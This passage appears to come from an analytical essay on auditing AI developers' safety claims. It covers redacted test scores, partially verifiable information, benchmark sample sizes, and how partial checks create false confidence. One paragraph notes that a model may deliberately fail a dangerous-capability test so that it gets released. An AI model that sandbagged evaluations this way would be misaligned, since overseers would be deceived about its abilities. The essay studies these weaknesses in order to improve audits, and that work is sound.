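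The blacked-out paragraph might likewise contain a bad score, or only an explanation of why the second test never took place. Suppose 50 of 100 developers finished such a test and 15 of them scored above the limit. The 35 with good scores publish them, while the 15 with bad scores and the 50 without a score all black out the paragraph. Only 15 of the 65 redactions, or 23 per cent, hide a bad score. Seeing a redaction should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the chance of a bad score from 15 to 23 per cent, but a reader who assumed that every redaction hid one would be wrong about 50 of the 65 developers.

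Organisations may withhold good results too. A developer may have to redact a reassuring score to protect the test, and some organisations feel no need to advertise. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research finding that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did, to stand out from the worst.

Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) studies a more general problem, in which the statements a person can make depend on the truth about that person. Information is *partially verifiable* when the facts rule out some false statements but not others. Information about the second test would be partially verifiable if an outsider could check any score the developer publishes but not whether a test took place.

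| What happened | Can claim a score of 12 | Can claim a score of 31 | Can claim there was no second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 12 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model scored 31 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody ran the test | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the problem, because every developer can make that claim. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) analyses similar cases, in which someone can always claim to have learned nothing. One remedy it mentions is a trusted third party who certifies that nothing has been withheld. For the redacted paragraph, this would be an auditor who can establish whether the second test took place, as well as read what the developer wrote about it.

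Green and Laffont asked when the *revelation principle* still holds under these conditions. According to this principle, any result that a set of rules can achieve can also be achieved by rules under which everyone tells the truth. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) adapts an example in which the principle fails. Type A can pass as B, B can pass as C, and C can pass as A. To reward A and B but not C, the organiser has to reward whoever passes as B, because a reward for passing as A would also go to C. Type A then gets the reward by claiming to be B. An auditor may therefore learn more by choosing which proof to demand than by asking developers to describe themselves truthfully.

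Ball and Kattwinkel's own model is closer to real audits, because each type passes a test with some probability. They assume that anyone who can pass a test can also fail it on purpose. An organiser can therefore reserve a reward for those who pass, but can't keep them from claiming a reward meant for those who fail. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where the developer gets permission to release an AI model that fails the tasks. Although success proves that the model has the ability, it may fail only because it didn't try.

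### Narrower room for error, or false comfort

Supporters argue that partial checks leave less room for error and create evidence that people can use later. Kaur accepts the common criticisms of safety tests but rejects the conclusion that the tests are nearly worthless. If a model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful answer. AdvBench, a public test, has 520 prompts, enough to detect harms that common.

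Jin and colleagues make a similar case for proving that a guardrail ran. They expect many small developers, some of them malicious, to publish AI agents. An honest developer could use the proof to distinguish itself from those that only claim to have a guardrail, and users could compare developers on that basis.

Evidence of a narrow fact can also become more useful with time. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, which would be much harder if the developers had never published the earlier versions. Silence can also become evidence later. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) describes how investors might detect that a manager withheld information. If investors learn bad news independently and the manager then reveals that things are not as bad as they fear, the manager probably had the information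 all along. Similarly, a developer that answered a rumour of a score of 40 by producing an old record showing 31 would reveal that it had withheld the result.

Critics reply that a partial check lends credibility to claims it never covered. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, show how this can happen. They built documents from factual claims with known labels and checked five claims at random in each. Half the documents were reliable, and each of the others contained two false or unsupported claims. With 10 claims per document, 22 per cent of the unreliable documents passed, and 82 per cent of the documents that passed were reliable. With 80 claims, those figures were 88 and 53 per cent, so passing barely raised the chance that a document was reliable above the initial 50 per cent.

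Over the same range, the share of all documents that passed rose from 61 to 94 per cent. A developer could therefore improve its chance of passing by padding a safety report with true but trivial statements. To keep confidence at 80 per cent or more, a reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. Bańka and Chudziak assumed that reviewers choose claims at random and never misjudge one. A sensible reviewer would start with the decisive inputs, which would make padding less effective.

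Kaur's work also supports the critics on the most serious harms, because it examined eight sets of safety tests and found them several orders of magnitude too small to provide good evidence about rare, catastrophic behaviour. Jin and colleagues suggest that users limit misplaced trust in guardrails that still miss unsafe content by insisting on ones that experts regard as best practice, but most users would then be relying on the experts' judgement.

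Critics also complain that partial checks draw effort towards whatever is easiest to prove. Brundage and colleagues, who support outside audits, worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". In the seven cases compared earlier, outsiders checked execution best and never established completeness. This is only weak evidence for the complaint, because completeness is harder to check and might have lagged anyway. Still, even if nobody cheated, staff might rely on a proof of execution and take less care over the records. If that raised the chance of false inputs from 0.20 to 0.30, it would cancel the entire gain from the proof.

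False comfort does the most damage when it changes a decision. Under Bańka and Chudziak's rule, something that has passed a check should be accepted only if confidence in it is at least *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*), where *V* is the value of accepting a reliable one and *L* is the loss from accepting an unreliable one. A hospital that would lose 19 times as much from an unsafe system as it would gain from a safe one needs 95 per cent confidence. In the earlier example, the proof of execution raises confidence from 90.9 to 93.0 per cent, so the hospital should still refuse the system. If it buys the system anyway because it hears "mathematically proved", the proof has made its decision worse. For a business that needs only 92 per cent confidence, the same proof would justify buying the system, provided that cheats have not switched routes.

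The developer could help both customers by stating next to the proof that it covers neither the inputs nor the quality of the test. That would do little to reduce the diversion of effort, which depends on what customers and regulators agree to pay for.
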